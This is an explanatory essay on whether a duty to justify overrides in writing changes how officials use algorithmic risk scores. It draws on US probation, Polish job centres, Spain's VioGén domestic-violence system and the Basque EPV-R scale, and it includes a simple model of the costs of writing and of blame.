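# Does having to justify an override in writing change how officials use algorithmic risk scores?

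## What a duty to give reasons is and how it could change a decision

A risk score is a number or level that estimates how likely a harmful event is. An official or a computer calculates it from a fixed list of factors. Police officers consult such scores when they decide how to protect someone who has reported a violent partner, and judges consult them when they set bail. Probation officers, prison staff and child-protection workers use other risk scores. The official usually makes the final decision, and a decision that departs from the score, or from the recommendation attached to it, is an override. Many agencies allow an override only if the official writes down the reason. This duty to give reasons adds only a little paperwork, but it could affect the decision in several ways, some of them opposed.

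### From a list of factors to an override

In the US federal probation system, officers rate each person under supervision on 15 factors, for a total score of 0 to 18. A score of 5 or less means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020, *Risk Assessment Overrides*). The risk level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

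The child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses statistical models instead. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another the chance that someone will call about the child again. Software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest score for any child in the case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that once a placement score reaches 18, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", which amounts to a strong recommendation to investigate. The models estimate the probabilities from data, but setting the cut-off at 18 required a judgement about how much risk justifies an investigation.

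An upward override treats a case as riskier than the score indicates, and a downward override treats it as less risky. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that a fixed list of factors can't cover everything relevant to a case. For example, a score based on age and criminal records can't account for a threat that a victim received this morning. Governments often rely on this argument. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 of these oversight policies and found that 14 relied mainly on the official's discretion, including all ten documents about contested American risk tools.

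### How the rules differ

A one-sided duty to give reasons applies only to overrides. In Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-welfare case system, for example, a caseworker who answers "yes" to the question about a policy override must tick at least one reason and type an explanation of up to 2,000 characters before the assessment can go through. If the caseworker answers "no", the remaining fields switch off and the calculated level stands. The override can change the level in only one direction, to "Intensive".

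Federal probation policy lets officers move people up or down. It separates overrides for listed categories, such as people convicted of sex offences or people with severe mental illness, from discretionary ones. The officer must supply a "comprehensive justification" for a discretionary override, and a supervisor must approve every override of either kind. The SLO County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019) sets out the steps for overriding the LS/CMI, the scoring tool used in San Luis Obispo County, California. The officer emails a request with reasons. A supervisor who agrees picks a code from a drop-down list ("Override Low to High", for example) and types a note of the supporting factors. A supervisor who refuses must also reply with reasons, so somebody in this county does have to defend the score in writing, but only after a colleague has challenged it.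 The procedure also allows temporary overrides of up to 90 days.

An agency may require a supervisor's approval for overrides in only one direction. In Allegheny County, a call worker needs approval to close a "mandatory screen-in" without an investigation, but not to investigate a call with a low score.

A two-sided duty requires written reasons for accepting the score as well as for rejecting it. None of the systems just described has a full version of it. It is attractive because officials can no longer save effort by agreeing with the score. The effect of any duty to give reasons may depend heavily on whether officials tick a box or write free text. Ticking a box takes seconds and gives auditors something to count, but an official can choose the closest option without much thought. Free text takes longer but lets officials record the particular fact that changed their mind.

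### Four ways the duty could act

Writing takes effort, and the most direct field evidence that this matters comes from Polish job centres. From 2014, counsellors there questioned unemployed people, and software sorted each person into one of three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Counsellors could change the profile if they typed a justification. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but that changes made up only 0.58% of all cases. The two sociologists name the written justification as one reason, because it took time and the ministry could inspect it. A warning highlighted in green reminded counsellors that the system registered every change. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated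 decision-making, puts the figure at just under 1 in 100 and mentions lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Both accounts are plausible, but neither compares the system with a version that lacked the writing requirement, so it is unknown how much of the reluctance came from the writing.

The duty could also make officials think again. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a mistaken flag. In both cases the official agrees with the machine, so a duty to justify only overrides would not apply. That duty falls on officials inclined to disagree, which would be useful against algorithm aversion, the habit of ignoring a tool after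 seeing it make mistakes. Laboratory experiments can test whether having to justify a decision produces more careful thought.

A written reason leaves a record that others can check. This makes process accountability possible, where officials answer for how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out. In medicine, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, designed an alert for clinicians who ordered antibiotics for colds and similar infections that antibiotics do not help. Clinicians had to type a reason, which other clinicians could read in the patient's file. If they left the box empty, the statement "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear in the file. Persell and colleagues expected the alert to work partly through colleagues' scrutiny and partly by making "no antibiotic"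 the default, the option that takes no extra work and that people regret less if it goes badly.

A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, reports that the alert had no significant effect in a pilot but cut inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points in the larger trial. The alert also summarised the treatment guideline, however, so the trial doesn't show that the writing caused the whole reduction. More fundamentally, the designers aimed the alert at prescriptions they already had good grounds to think were wrong, whereas an official who overrides a risk score may be right.

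Finally, the duty can shift blame. Defensive decision-making means choosing the option that is easiest to defend later over the one judged best. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The managers reported 2.5 on average, and 80% reported at least one. The study identified the search for culprits after failures as a major cause. The figures are self-reported, and the managers did not work with risk scores. *Coping with uncertainty*, by Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), reports a scenario experiment with 315 managers. A lack of psychological safety (confidence that colleagues will not punish an admitted mistake) increased defensive choices when leaders also seemed inauthentic.

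An officer who accepts a low score to avoid blame is acting defensively but not cautiously, because the decision risks someone else's safety. A duty to give reasons only for overrides could encourage this, since an override is recorded with the officer's name and reasoning, while an acceptance can be attributed to the tool.

### A simple model of cost and blame

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers describe no real agency. A police officer has a case that the score places at a low level. Let *p* be the officer's own estimate of the risk of an attack, *b* the harm that protection would avert if the attack were coming, *k* the cost of the protection, and *c* the extra cost of writing up an override. The officer raises the level when

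*p·b − k > c*

If *b* is 100 and *k* is 10, an officer with no duty to write (*c* = 0) raises the level whenever *p* is above 0.10. A one-sided duty with *c* = 5 moves the threshold to 0.15, because 100 × 0.15 − 10 = 5. An officer who puts the risk at 12% would have raised the level without the duty but now leaves it low. If agreeing with the score also requires an equally burdensome note, the burden is the same either way and the threshold returns to 0.10.

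When a case is scored high, lowering the level saves *k* and exposes the person to an expected harm of *p·b*, so the officer lowers it when *k − p·b > c*. The one-sided duty reduces the risk below which the officer lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.05. Under this duty, when the risk is between 0.05 and 0.15, the officer follows the score whether it is high or low.

A duty to give reasons can raise the average quality of overrides while discouraging some that are worth making. Suppose the officer sees some danger in 20 cases with low scores, and puts the risk of an attack at 12% in ten of them and at 30% in the other ten. With no duty the officer raises all 20, but with the one-sided duty the officer raises only the ten at 30%. Override quality is how often departures from the score turn out better than following it would have. Here a departure turns out better if an attack really was coming,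 and overriding is worthwhile when the chance of that is above 10%. If the officer's estimates are correct, the duty lifts override quality from 21% to 30%. But the ten abandoned overrides were worth making, because together they would have averted 120 units of expected harm for 100 units of protection.

Now suppose that a vivid but irrelevant detail misled the officer about the second ten cases, and their true risk is 5%. The duty then removes the ten sound overrides and keeps the ten bad ones, and quality drops from 8.5% to 5%. The effort of writing, *c*, filters out overrides the officer is lukewarm about. Those are the bad overrides only if the officer is more confident in sound overrides than in bad ones, and *c* does not ensure that. If writing also prompts the officer to look at the evidence again, the gain comes from a better *p*.

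Blame differs from effort because the officer bears it only when things go wrong. Suppose the officer suffers a personal loss of 100 if an attack follows a decision to lower the level. Including the effort of writing, the officer now lowers a high score only when the risk is below 0.025. A needless upward override usually attracts far less attention. If it causes the officer 1 unit of embarrassment, the threshold for raising a low score rises only from 0.15 to about 0.16. Blame can also cancel the effect of having to write. If the agency penalises an officer by 50 for having left a low score in place before an attack, the threshold for raising falls back to 0.10.

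| Rule (illustrative figures) | Officer raises a low score if risk is above | Officer lowers a high score if risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to give reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One-sided duty costing 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Two-sided duty costing 5 either way | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One-sided duty, plus blame of 100 if an attack follows a lowered level | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| One-sided duty, plus blame of 50 if an attack follows a low score left in place | 0.10 | 0.05 |

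*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the effect of blame formally. Its decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as release, and suffers an extra loss after an error that went against the algorithm's recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that this loss could come from fear of audits and public backlash. Without it, the decision-maker takes the risky action when the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than the loss from needless caution divided by the sum of the losses from the two possible errors. When the algorithm recommends the safe action, the extra loss is added to the denominator, which lowers the threshold. With the figures above, the loss is 10 for needless caution and 90 for a wrongly lowered level (the harm of 100 minus the 10 saved), so blame of 100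 lowers the threshold from 10/100 to 10/200, even if no one has to write a justification.

As a result, McLaughlin and Spiess show, people follow the recommendation too often and fail to use what only they know about the case. One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. Their work is theoretical, and they did not observe judges or police officers.

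In the federal probation records, officers raised risk levels far more often than they lowered them, as they might if they wanted to avoid blame. Of the 259,571 people in the data that Cohen and colleagues analysed, roughly 22,000 scored high, and officers lowered the level for 33 of them. About 82,000 scored low, and officers raised the level for nearly 12,800. The policy on sex offences accounts for some of the gap, but among discretionary overrides alone, officers still lowered the level for only 32 high scorers and raised it for 6,851 low scorers. Officers may have thought the high scores were correct, and the records do not show their motives.

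### What the writing costs in time

The time required depends heavily on whether officials must also write a note when they agree with the score. If an agency makes 1,000 assessments a month, officials override 5% of them, and each note takes ten minutes, a one-sided duty produces 50 notes and takes about 8 hours a month. A two-sided duty produces 1,000 notes and takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time employee's working month.

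To remove the extra burden of disagreeing, an agency has to make agreeing about as much work. It could save time by accepting a one-minute note for agreement, which would cut the total to about 24 hours, but this would bring back most of the original imbalance. If ten minutes of writing is a burden of 5 units for the officer and one minute is a burden of half a unit, overriding is again more burdensome than agreeing, by 4.5 units, and the threshold in the model rises to 0.145.

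Even a short written justification can add a lot to the time a case takes. In Polish job centres in 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes at most, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. A justification that took ten minutes to write would have taken more than twice as long as any of those interviews.

### Reading an override rate

Four outcomes matter for judging a duty to give reasons: the override rate (the share of scored cases in which the official departs from the score), the quality of the overrides, the time the duty takes, and who is held responsible when a decision goes wrong. Official reports tend to feature the override rate because it is the easiest to collect, though it is also the easiest to misread.

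Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a formal reason to separate how often people override from how well they choose when to do so. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. They split the person's shortfall from an ideally rational decision-maker into the loss from following the machine too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Two officials with the same override rate can therefore differ in the second loss.

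An experiment on used-car prices shows that people can override an algorithm less often without getting better at judging when to override it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When those two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, although agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. Pricing used cars differs from a probation officer's work, and nobody's safety depended on the answers, but the override rate in a court or police force could fall in the same way, without officials getting better at choosing which cases to override.

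Written reasons and a supervisor's signature do not guarantee sound overrides either. Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and the adjusted levels predicted rearrest within two years. They measured the chance that a person who was rearrested had a higher level than a person who was not, with 0.5 equal to a coin toss. For discretionary overrides, which needed a comprehensive justification, this fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.63 with the adjusted ones. The most common reason officers gave was substance abuse, which the tool already counts. However, officers supervise people at higher levels more closely, which may have prevented some arrests and made sound overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues dismiss this possibility because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels, but both sets contain the same people, so the rate could not have differed.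 The data also do not include officers who were free to override without giving reasons.

A duty to explain only overrides can affect who is held responsible for a bad outcome. If an official overrode the score, an investigator will find a name and an explanation to criticize, whereas if the official accepted it, the file may contain only the score. Green argues that human oversight already lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's errors onto front-line staff, and this uneven record could make that easier when the staff member had disagreed with the score.

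So a low override rate does not by itself show why officials follow a score. This applies to Poland's 0.58% and to Spain's roughly 5%, which is implied by police accepting about 95% of the risk levels computed by VioGén, the national system for domestic violence cases. The score may be right nearly every time, officials may defer to it out of automation bias, or they may disagree quite often but decide that the note is not worth writing. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to any duty. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model judges who follow a score more as they see it in more of their cases, and less as they receive more high-risk warnings or see it make mistakes. A simple comparison of override rates before and after a new rule would mix such changes with the effect of the rule.

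Officials can also act on disagreement before a score is calculated, through the answers they enter. Polish counsellors chose which preset answers to tick, and their list of 22 obstacles to work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about ticking "too much competition" for people with no formal address. That choice fed into the profile, needed no justification, and is not counted in the 0.58%.

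## Spain's VioGén: police who may raise the risk level but not lower it

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for assessing and tracking cases of violence by men against their current or former partners. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. Like Ohio's child-welfare caseworkers, Spanish officers can override the calculated risk level in only one direction, by raising it.

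The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the current rules. This protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and replaced one from 2019. By the ministry's count, police made more than 7.1 million risk assessments, covering over 831,500 women, between the system's launch in July 2007 and January 2025. The override and homicide figures below all come from versions of the system that predate the new protocol.

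### From the complaint to the judge

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid went to the police after her husband beat her in their flat outside Madrid. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether her husband had used a weapon and whether there were economic problems. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and Hemid went home. Her husband later killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the case.

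Under the 2025 rules, the officer who takes a complaint first looks up the woman and the man in VioGén and opens a case if there isn't one. The investigating officers then complete the VPR form (*Valoración Policial del Riesgo*, or police risk assessment). They have to fill it in themselves rather than hand it to the woman, and should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and the officers who went to the scene. They answer yes, no or "don't know" for each indicator, and should use "don't know" as little as possible.

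The program adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for VPR4.0, an earlier version of the form. The cut-off between low and medium risk was 21.886. The developers chose the cut-offs partly to keep missed cases rare and partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources police had for protecting them.

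The form previously produced five risk levels. The 2025 rules dropped the lowest, "unappreciated" risk, partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme.

Under the Instruction, the officer then adopts the final assessment "in agreement or disagreement" with the program, but can only raise the risk level, not lower it. To raise it, the officer must believe that a higher level is necessary to protect the woman better, and must base this on signs that the form's indicators do not capture. On a strict reading, an officer cannot override the level just because they think the form gives too little weight to threats, which it already counts. The same condition would rule out the overrides for substance abuse that were common in US federal probation.

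Officers must finish an assessment before the woman leaves the station, but they can redo the form as often as they need until they send the case file to the judge, within 72 hours at most. Only the final version goes into the file. Suppose a woman's sister tells police the next morning that the husband has threatened to kill himself. If the form asks about suicide threats, the officers can correct that answer and have the program recalculate the risk level, which may go up without an override. An override rate doesn't capture these changes, just as it doesn't capture the answers that Polish counsellors picked.

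Each level carries mandatory police measures and a deadline for the next routine reassessment.

| Level | Examples of police measures | Reassessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, advice on self-protection, contact by phone or in person | 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | Occasional random patrols at the woman's home and workplace, an escort to court if there may be a risk | 30 days |
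| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection of the woman in person, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

Officers may add any other measure they think useful, whatever the risk level. An officer who is worried about a woman rated low risk can arrange patrols past her home without raising her risk level, and this disagreement won't appear in an override rate either.

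The program also generates the report that goes to the judge and the prosecutor. The report always contains the answer to every indicator and the result of the assessment, but it is not required to include an officer's reasons for raising the level. If a certain combination of answers suggests that the violence could become lethal, the program marks the case as one of "special relevance" and adds a notice recommending further assessment by the court.

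Police use a second form, the VPER, for later reassessments. They may again raise the calculated level but not lower it, so the level comes down only if the answers change. They can, however, close a low-risk case with no court measures in force if they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent.

### Do officers have to explain a higher level?

The Eticas audit does not support the claim that VioGén's design obliges officers to write additional reports explaining why they disagree with the program. Martínez Cristóbal (2026) makes this claim in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, citing only the audit, and uses it, along with heavy workloads, to explain why officers so rarely depart from the calculated level. If the claim were right, VioGén would be one of the largest examples of a one-sided duty to give reasons.

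Eticas mentions written justifications only among its recommendations. It proposes a new requirement that a police report justifying the score accompany it, whether officers raise the level or leave it unchanged. Martínez Cristóbal may have mistaken this proposal for a description of the existing system. He also misreports the audit elsewhere, stating that more than 80% of the women interviewed were in a state of shock, whereas Eticas found that over 80% reported various problems with the questionnaire. His article also lists five risk levels while citing the 2025 Instruction, which has four.

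The Instruction does not require officers to justify raising a level, either at the first assessment or later. Its definition of risk assessment allows them to change the result and to make "the observations they consider" appropriate, so comments are optional. When a reassessment ends in a higher level, police must send the result to the judge with a covering letter, whether or not an officer overrode the program. The letter must give the case reference but need not give reasons.

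The same document does require written explanations when police close certain cases. They can close a case at any risk level if, for example, they have been unable to find the woman for three months. They can also close one at low or medium risk, with no court measures in force, if she repeatedly refuses protection. In both situations they must record the specific causes and what they did beforehand. The published rules thus require reasons for withdrawing protection but not for increasing it. In the previous section's model, this adds the effort of writing to the decision that could expose a woman to more danger.

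A duty to give written reasons could still exist outside the Instruction, which refers officers to a separate procedure guide on interpreting the indicators and completing the forms. Officers might also have to type something before the software saves a change. Neither Eticas nor Martínez Cristóbal cites the guide or the software as evidence for such a requirement. As documented, officers may explain an override but do not have to, so Spain's low override rate is not evidence that having to write reasons discourages overrides.

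The rule is harder to enforce when the explanation is optional. Officers are allowed to raise a level only because of signs the form doesn't cover, but without a note, a supervisor can't easily check whether there were any. A judge who receives the file may also see a higher level than the indicators seem to justify and not know what worried the officer. Eticas gives a similar reason for its proposal, which it expects to help judges interpret the scores and make police more accountable for them.

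The proposal would take time, though perhaps less than expected. Police have averaged about 400,000 assessments a year since 2007. If each report took ten minutes, which is an assumption because no measurement exists, reporting on every assessment would take about 68,000 hours a year. If officers wrote reports only when they raised the level, and did so in 5% of assessments, the total would be about 3,400 hours. The 68,000 hours would come to roughly two hours a year for each of the system's 31,352 police users, or about 34 hours each if the work fell entirely on the roughly 2,000 officers who, according to Eticas, specialise in gender violence.

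### Where the 95% figure comes from

The claim that police accept 95% of VioGén's levels goes back to a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona at the Autonomous University of Madrid. Eticas takes the figure from the thesis, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* attributes it to "a 2014 study". In a 2026 article, Martínez Cristóbal takes the matching 5%, the share of levels police don't accept, from Eticas, so that figure is at least twelve years old. Officials told the New York Times in 2024, in the article that The Star reprinted, that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. The officials may have had newer data that happened to match, but none of these sources gives a rate calculated from later cases.

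The figure's age matters because the system has changed. The thesis predates VPR4.0, which the developers built from cases reported in late 2015, as well as the 2019 form and the 2025 rules. Between 2015 and 2021, the share of active cases at the "unappreciated" level fell from 68% to 45%, while the share at medium or above rose from about 6% to 13%. These numbers come from a table by Eticas, which nevertheless describes the distribution as stable. If the program now puts more women at higher levels by itself, officers may have less reason to override it, and the override rate could have fallen even if they were just as willing to disagree.

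Eticas also gives its 95% figure two different meanings. In most places it is the share of cases in which officers keep the automatic level, but in one place it is the share of officers who chose not to alter the score. These shares can differ widely, as they did in the Polish job centres.

Even as a share of cases, the 95% acceptance rate can overstate how often officers agree with the program, because an officer who thinks a level is too high can't lower it, and the case counts as acceptance. Suppose officers thought 5% of levels were too low and 10% were too high, and changed them whenever the rules allowed. The records would show 95% acceptance, although officers disagreed with 15% of the levels. Comparing Spain's 5% override rate with that of a system that allows changes in both directions would therefore be misleading.

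Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. But a low override rate does not by itself show that officers defer to the system, and Spanish officers can also respond to a worry by correcting answers or adding patrols instead of changing the level. Comparing override rates before and after a rule change could help show why officers keep the levels, but neither Eticas nor Martínez Cristóbal reports such a comparison. The new protocol of June 2025 would make one possible if the ministry publishes how many levels officers raised in the months before and after it. The removal of the lowest level at the same time would complicate the comparison, because officers no longer decide whether to raise a woman from "unappreciated" to low.

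### Workload

The evidence that busy officers override less is weak. Eticas cites a 2020 article by Estévez Mendoza for the observation that officers relied more on the automatic level when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no numbers. The audit's introduction attributes the idea to what "some suggest", while its findings present it as fact that the 5% override rate falls when officers feel overworked. Eticas acknowledges that it has no data on how workload affects women's rights, chances and protection. So even if overworked officers do raise fewer levels, there is no estimate of how many women lose protection as a result.

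The growth in police work is better documented. Active cases rose from about 52,000 in 2015 to 69,500 in 2021. Cases at medium risk or above, which require much more police work, roughly tripled over the same period, from 3,000 to 8,900. About 27,000 officers monitored cases, and most were not specialists.

Raising a level creates more work for the police. Over 90 days, a woman at low risk with no court measures in force needs one routine reassessment. At medium risk she needs three, at high risk about 13, and at extreme risk 30. The patrols and checks on the man add to this work. If the measures exceed what the officers can provide, the Instruction requires them to inform their superiors and record the problem in VioGén. An officer may therefore hesitate to raise a level because of the extra work. If officers also had to write down their reasons, spending ten minutes on this would add little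 to the work an override creates, particularly one to high or extreme risk.

This makes it hard to infer the effect of paperwork from Spanish override rates. Martínez Cristóbal attributes officers' acceptance of the risk levels to both workload and the supposed reports, without data to separate them. A study could separate them by looking at upward overrides that add little protective work. If busy officers avoided these too, the effort of making and explaining the change would be a more likely cause than the shortage of patrols.

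### What the homicides can show about overrides

The strongest criticism of VioGén concerns women whom it placed at low risk and whose partners then killed them. The article in The Star describes a review of 98 homicides in which 55 of the women (56%) had negligible or low scores. The review covers only women who died, and almost all the women with low scores survived, so the 56% figure does not establish that officers should have raised those levels.

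Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at two universities in Valencia, report in a research poster that the share of cases in which a killing occurred rose with the risk level. Using data from 2013 to 2015, they put it at 0.01% for "unappreciated" risk, 0.02% for low, 0.05% for medium and 0.32% above that. The table below applies these rates to the active cases that Eticas lists for 2021.

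| Level | Active cases in 2021 | Killings per case | Expected killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 31,500 | 0.01% | 3.1 |
| Low | 29,100 | 0.02% | 5.8 |
| Medium | 8,400 | 0.05% | 4.2 |
| High and extreme | 590 | 0.32% | 1.9 |

About 9 of the 15 expected killings, or 60%, fall in the two lowest levels, close to the 56% in the review. A score that ranks women correctly by risk can still leave most of the killings at its lowest levels, because most of the women are there. The calculation combines different years and uses rounded rates, so it shows only that the review's figure is unsurprising. Preventing those 9 killings through overrides would have been hard, because officers would have had to pick out roughly one woman in 7,000 or raise the level of some 60,000 women.

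A low risk level before a killing can also have causes that an override would not have fixed. The man's behaviour may have changed after the assessment, or the answers may have been wrong, in which case the remedy was to complete the form again. Wrong answers are a realistic possibility because women often answer just after an attack. One of the 31 women whom Eticas interviewed had an anxiety attack during the questionnaire and went to hospital. Others remembered being confused and finding questions ambiguous. The sample came through a foundation's network of survivors and does not represent all the women in VioGén, but these accounts give officers good reason to use the 72 hours they have for corrections.

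A higher risk level would not necessarily have saved a woman's life either. Eticas examined court records on 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported their partners, and found that 44% had received a protection order. It counts the other 56% as cases that VioGén missed, but judges decide on protection orders and the records do not include the women's VioGén levels. Judges had granted orders to 6 of the 21 women without children and 48 of the 100 with children, which Eticas presents as evidence that VioGén gave childless women lower scores. The difference could equally have arisen in court, as Eticas partly recognises when it notes that the data reflect the whole system, including the judge's decision.

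None of this shows that officers were right to accept the 55 low scores. Some may have known about a danger that the form left out and done nothing. To find out, a reviewer would need to see what officers knew at the time and read similar files on women who survived, preferably without knowing which women had survived. Warning signs that appeared just as often among the survivors would have been of little use to an officer deciding whether to raise a level.

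Officers may be able to correct a consistent error in the scores of women born abroad. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that these women were overrepresented at the lower risk levels. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first complaint, which the program treats as a sign of lower risk. But among women killed after making a complaint between 2015 and 2021, 41 were born abroad and 43 in Spain, and the researchers calculated that the rate was about five times higher for those born abroad. They suggest that these women may suffer as much repeat violence but go back to the police less often. If the form does not ask whether a woman is afraid to return to the station, an officer who learns that she is could use that to justify raising her risk level. Correcting the form would be more dependable than relying on officers to notice this in each case.

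### The ministry's defence and the call for a review

The ministry answers the charge of automation by saying that officers make the decision. According to the Instruction, the assessment does not rest on the algorithm alone, because officers can change the result when they have information that warrants it. The program does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs do not shift as it runs. The fixed cut-offs also weaken Eticas's claim that the system assigns only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. The developers did consider resources when they set the cut-offs, but a budget cut would not by itself move a woman to a lower level.

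The ministry can also point to validation results. In 2019 it added a scale for the risk of lethal violence, which produces the "special relevance" warnings. The developers report that the scale flagged 84% of the homicide cases in their study and left 60% of the others unflagged. When a homicide case was compared with another case, the scale ranked the homicide case higher 80% of the time. For violence in general, Martínez Garay and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that using VioGén reduces repeat attacks and that the algorithm seems to work reasonably well.

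The scale's warnings are imprecise despite its good validation results. In an average month between January and September 2024, about 11,000 cases carried the "special relevance" label. About 16 women a year are killed by a partner or former partner whom they had previously reported. Martínez Garay and colleagues calculate that even if the scale flags 13 of these women, there are 846 flagged cases for each of those killings. They consider extra police protection for all the flagged women reasonable if resources allow, but not the preventive imprisonment of all the men. Their argument supports letting officers raise a level freely, since a mistaken increase takes up police time and nobody goes to prison because of the level alone. It gives less support to the ban on lowering levels, which stops officers from moving that time to women who may need it more.

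Outsiders have had little chance to test any of this. Eticas objects that people who built VioGén, or who work for the ministry and the police, carried out most of the research on it. Its examples include López-Ossorio, González and colleagues' *Validation and Calibration of the Spanish Police Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment System* (2019). Eticas offered to audit the system from the inside for free, but the ministry never accepted or released the original data.

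In October 2026 the Madrid region asked for a review of VioGén. To assess overrides, reviewers would need the calculated and final levels for each assessment, any observations the officer typed, and records of any later attacks. They could then compare women whose level officers had raised with women who had the same calculated level and similar answers but whose level was unchanged. If the women with raised levels suffered fewer attacks, the extra protection may have worked, or officers may have raised the level for women who were not in greater danger. The typed observations would help distinguish between these explanations, but only for overrides that officers had chosen to explain.

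## Basque courts and Catalan prisons: scores passed on to a second decision-maker

VioGén's results also reach a judge, but there is more evidence from two regional systems about what happens to a score once a judge has it. In the Basque Country, police score the danger from a violent partner, and a judge then decides whether to order him to keep away. In Catalonia, prison staff score a prisoner's risk, and courts hear disputes about leave and open prison conditions.

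Spanish judges must give reasons for their decisions whether or not they agree with a score. This requirement is weaker than a two-sided duty to give reasons, because a judge can justify an order from the facts of the case without mentioning the score.

### The Basque scale

The EPV-R is a scale for predicting severe violence against a partner. Psychologists developed it with the Ertzaintza, the Basque police, who had too few officers able to assess such cases. It has 20 items, worth up to three points each, and a maximum score of 48. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* gives the cut-offs as a chief inspector explained them: more than 24 points means severe risk, more than 18 high, more than 10 medium and less than 9 low, which leaves scores of 9 and 10 without a level.

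Officers have to ask at least 12 of the questions, including six of the most heavily weighted. Several answers depend on the officer's judgement. One item is whether the man or the woman is foreign, which police take to mean from a non-Western culture, though they have no list of countries. Another is intense jealousy, which can add from 0 to 3 points. Two officers who disagree about a man's jealousy could therefore give the same case 8 points, which is low risk, or 11, which is medium.

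As with VioGén, officers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. The chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that they "normally" increase it, which could mean that officers raise most levels or only that they raise the level when they change it. The force does not count overrides, so the rate is unknown. The article mentions no requirement to explain an increase.

The police send the result to the court with the complaint, medical information and other documents. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024), in *Judging the algorithm*, report that the judge receives the score without an explanation of how it was produced. If officers leave questions unanswered, the revised scale fills the gaps with averages, and the judge cannot tell whether a total is based on 12 answers or 20.

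Sending a score along with the evidence behind it also creates a risk of double counting. A judge who reads that a man threatened his wife with a knife, and then sees a high score, may treat the score as a second reason for concern, even though the threat contributed to the score.

### How often the scale misses severe violence

Valdivia and colleagues' main statistical criticism is that the scale misses more than half of severe cases. Their figures come from the 1,081 cases, reported in 2005 and 2006, that the developers used to build the original EPV. That version gave one point per item, for a maximum of 20, and the developers set the cut-off at 10.

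| How police classed the case | Scale says severe | Scale says not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 129 | 140 |
| Not severe | 151 | 661 |

The scale missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, or 52%. It was right in 73% of all cases, but calling every case "not severe" would have been right in 75%. More than one in six of the 801 cases it classed as not severe were actually severe. This last figure is the most useful to a judge, who sees the score and has to interpret it.

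These numbers come from the 20-point version of the scale, not the 48-point version now in use, and "severe" refers to how police classed violence that had already happened, not to what the men did next. They therefore do not measure how often the current scale fails to predict an attack. The developers also tested the scale on the same cases they had used to choose its items, which usually makes a scale look better than it is.

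A cut-off of 8 would have caught about 45 more severe cases but produced roughly 130 more false alarms. The developers wanted to balance the two errors. Valdivia and colleagues object that missing a severe case is worse, since a woman may die. A judge who receives only the result doesn't know that the developers made this trade-off.

They also worry that judges will misread the word "low". The scale compares men already reported to the police, so a man with a low score is rated less dangerous than other reported men but may still be dangerous.

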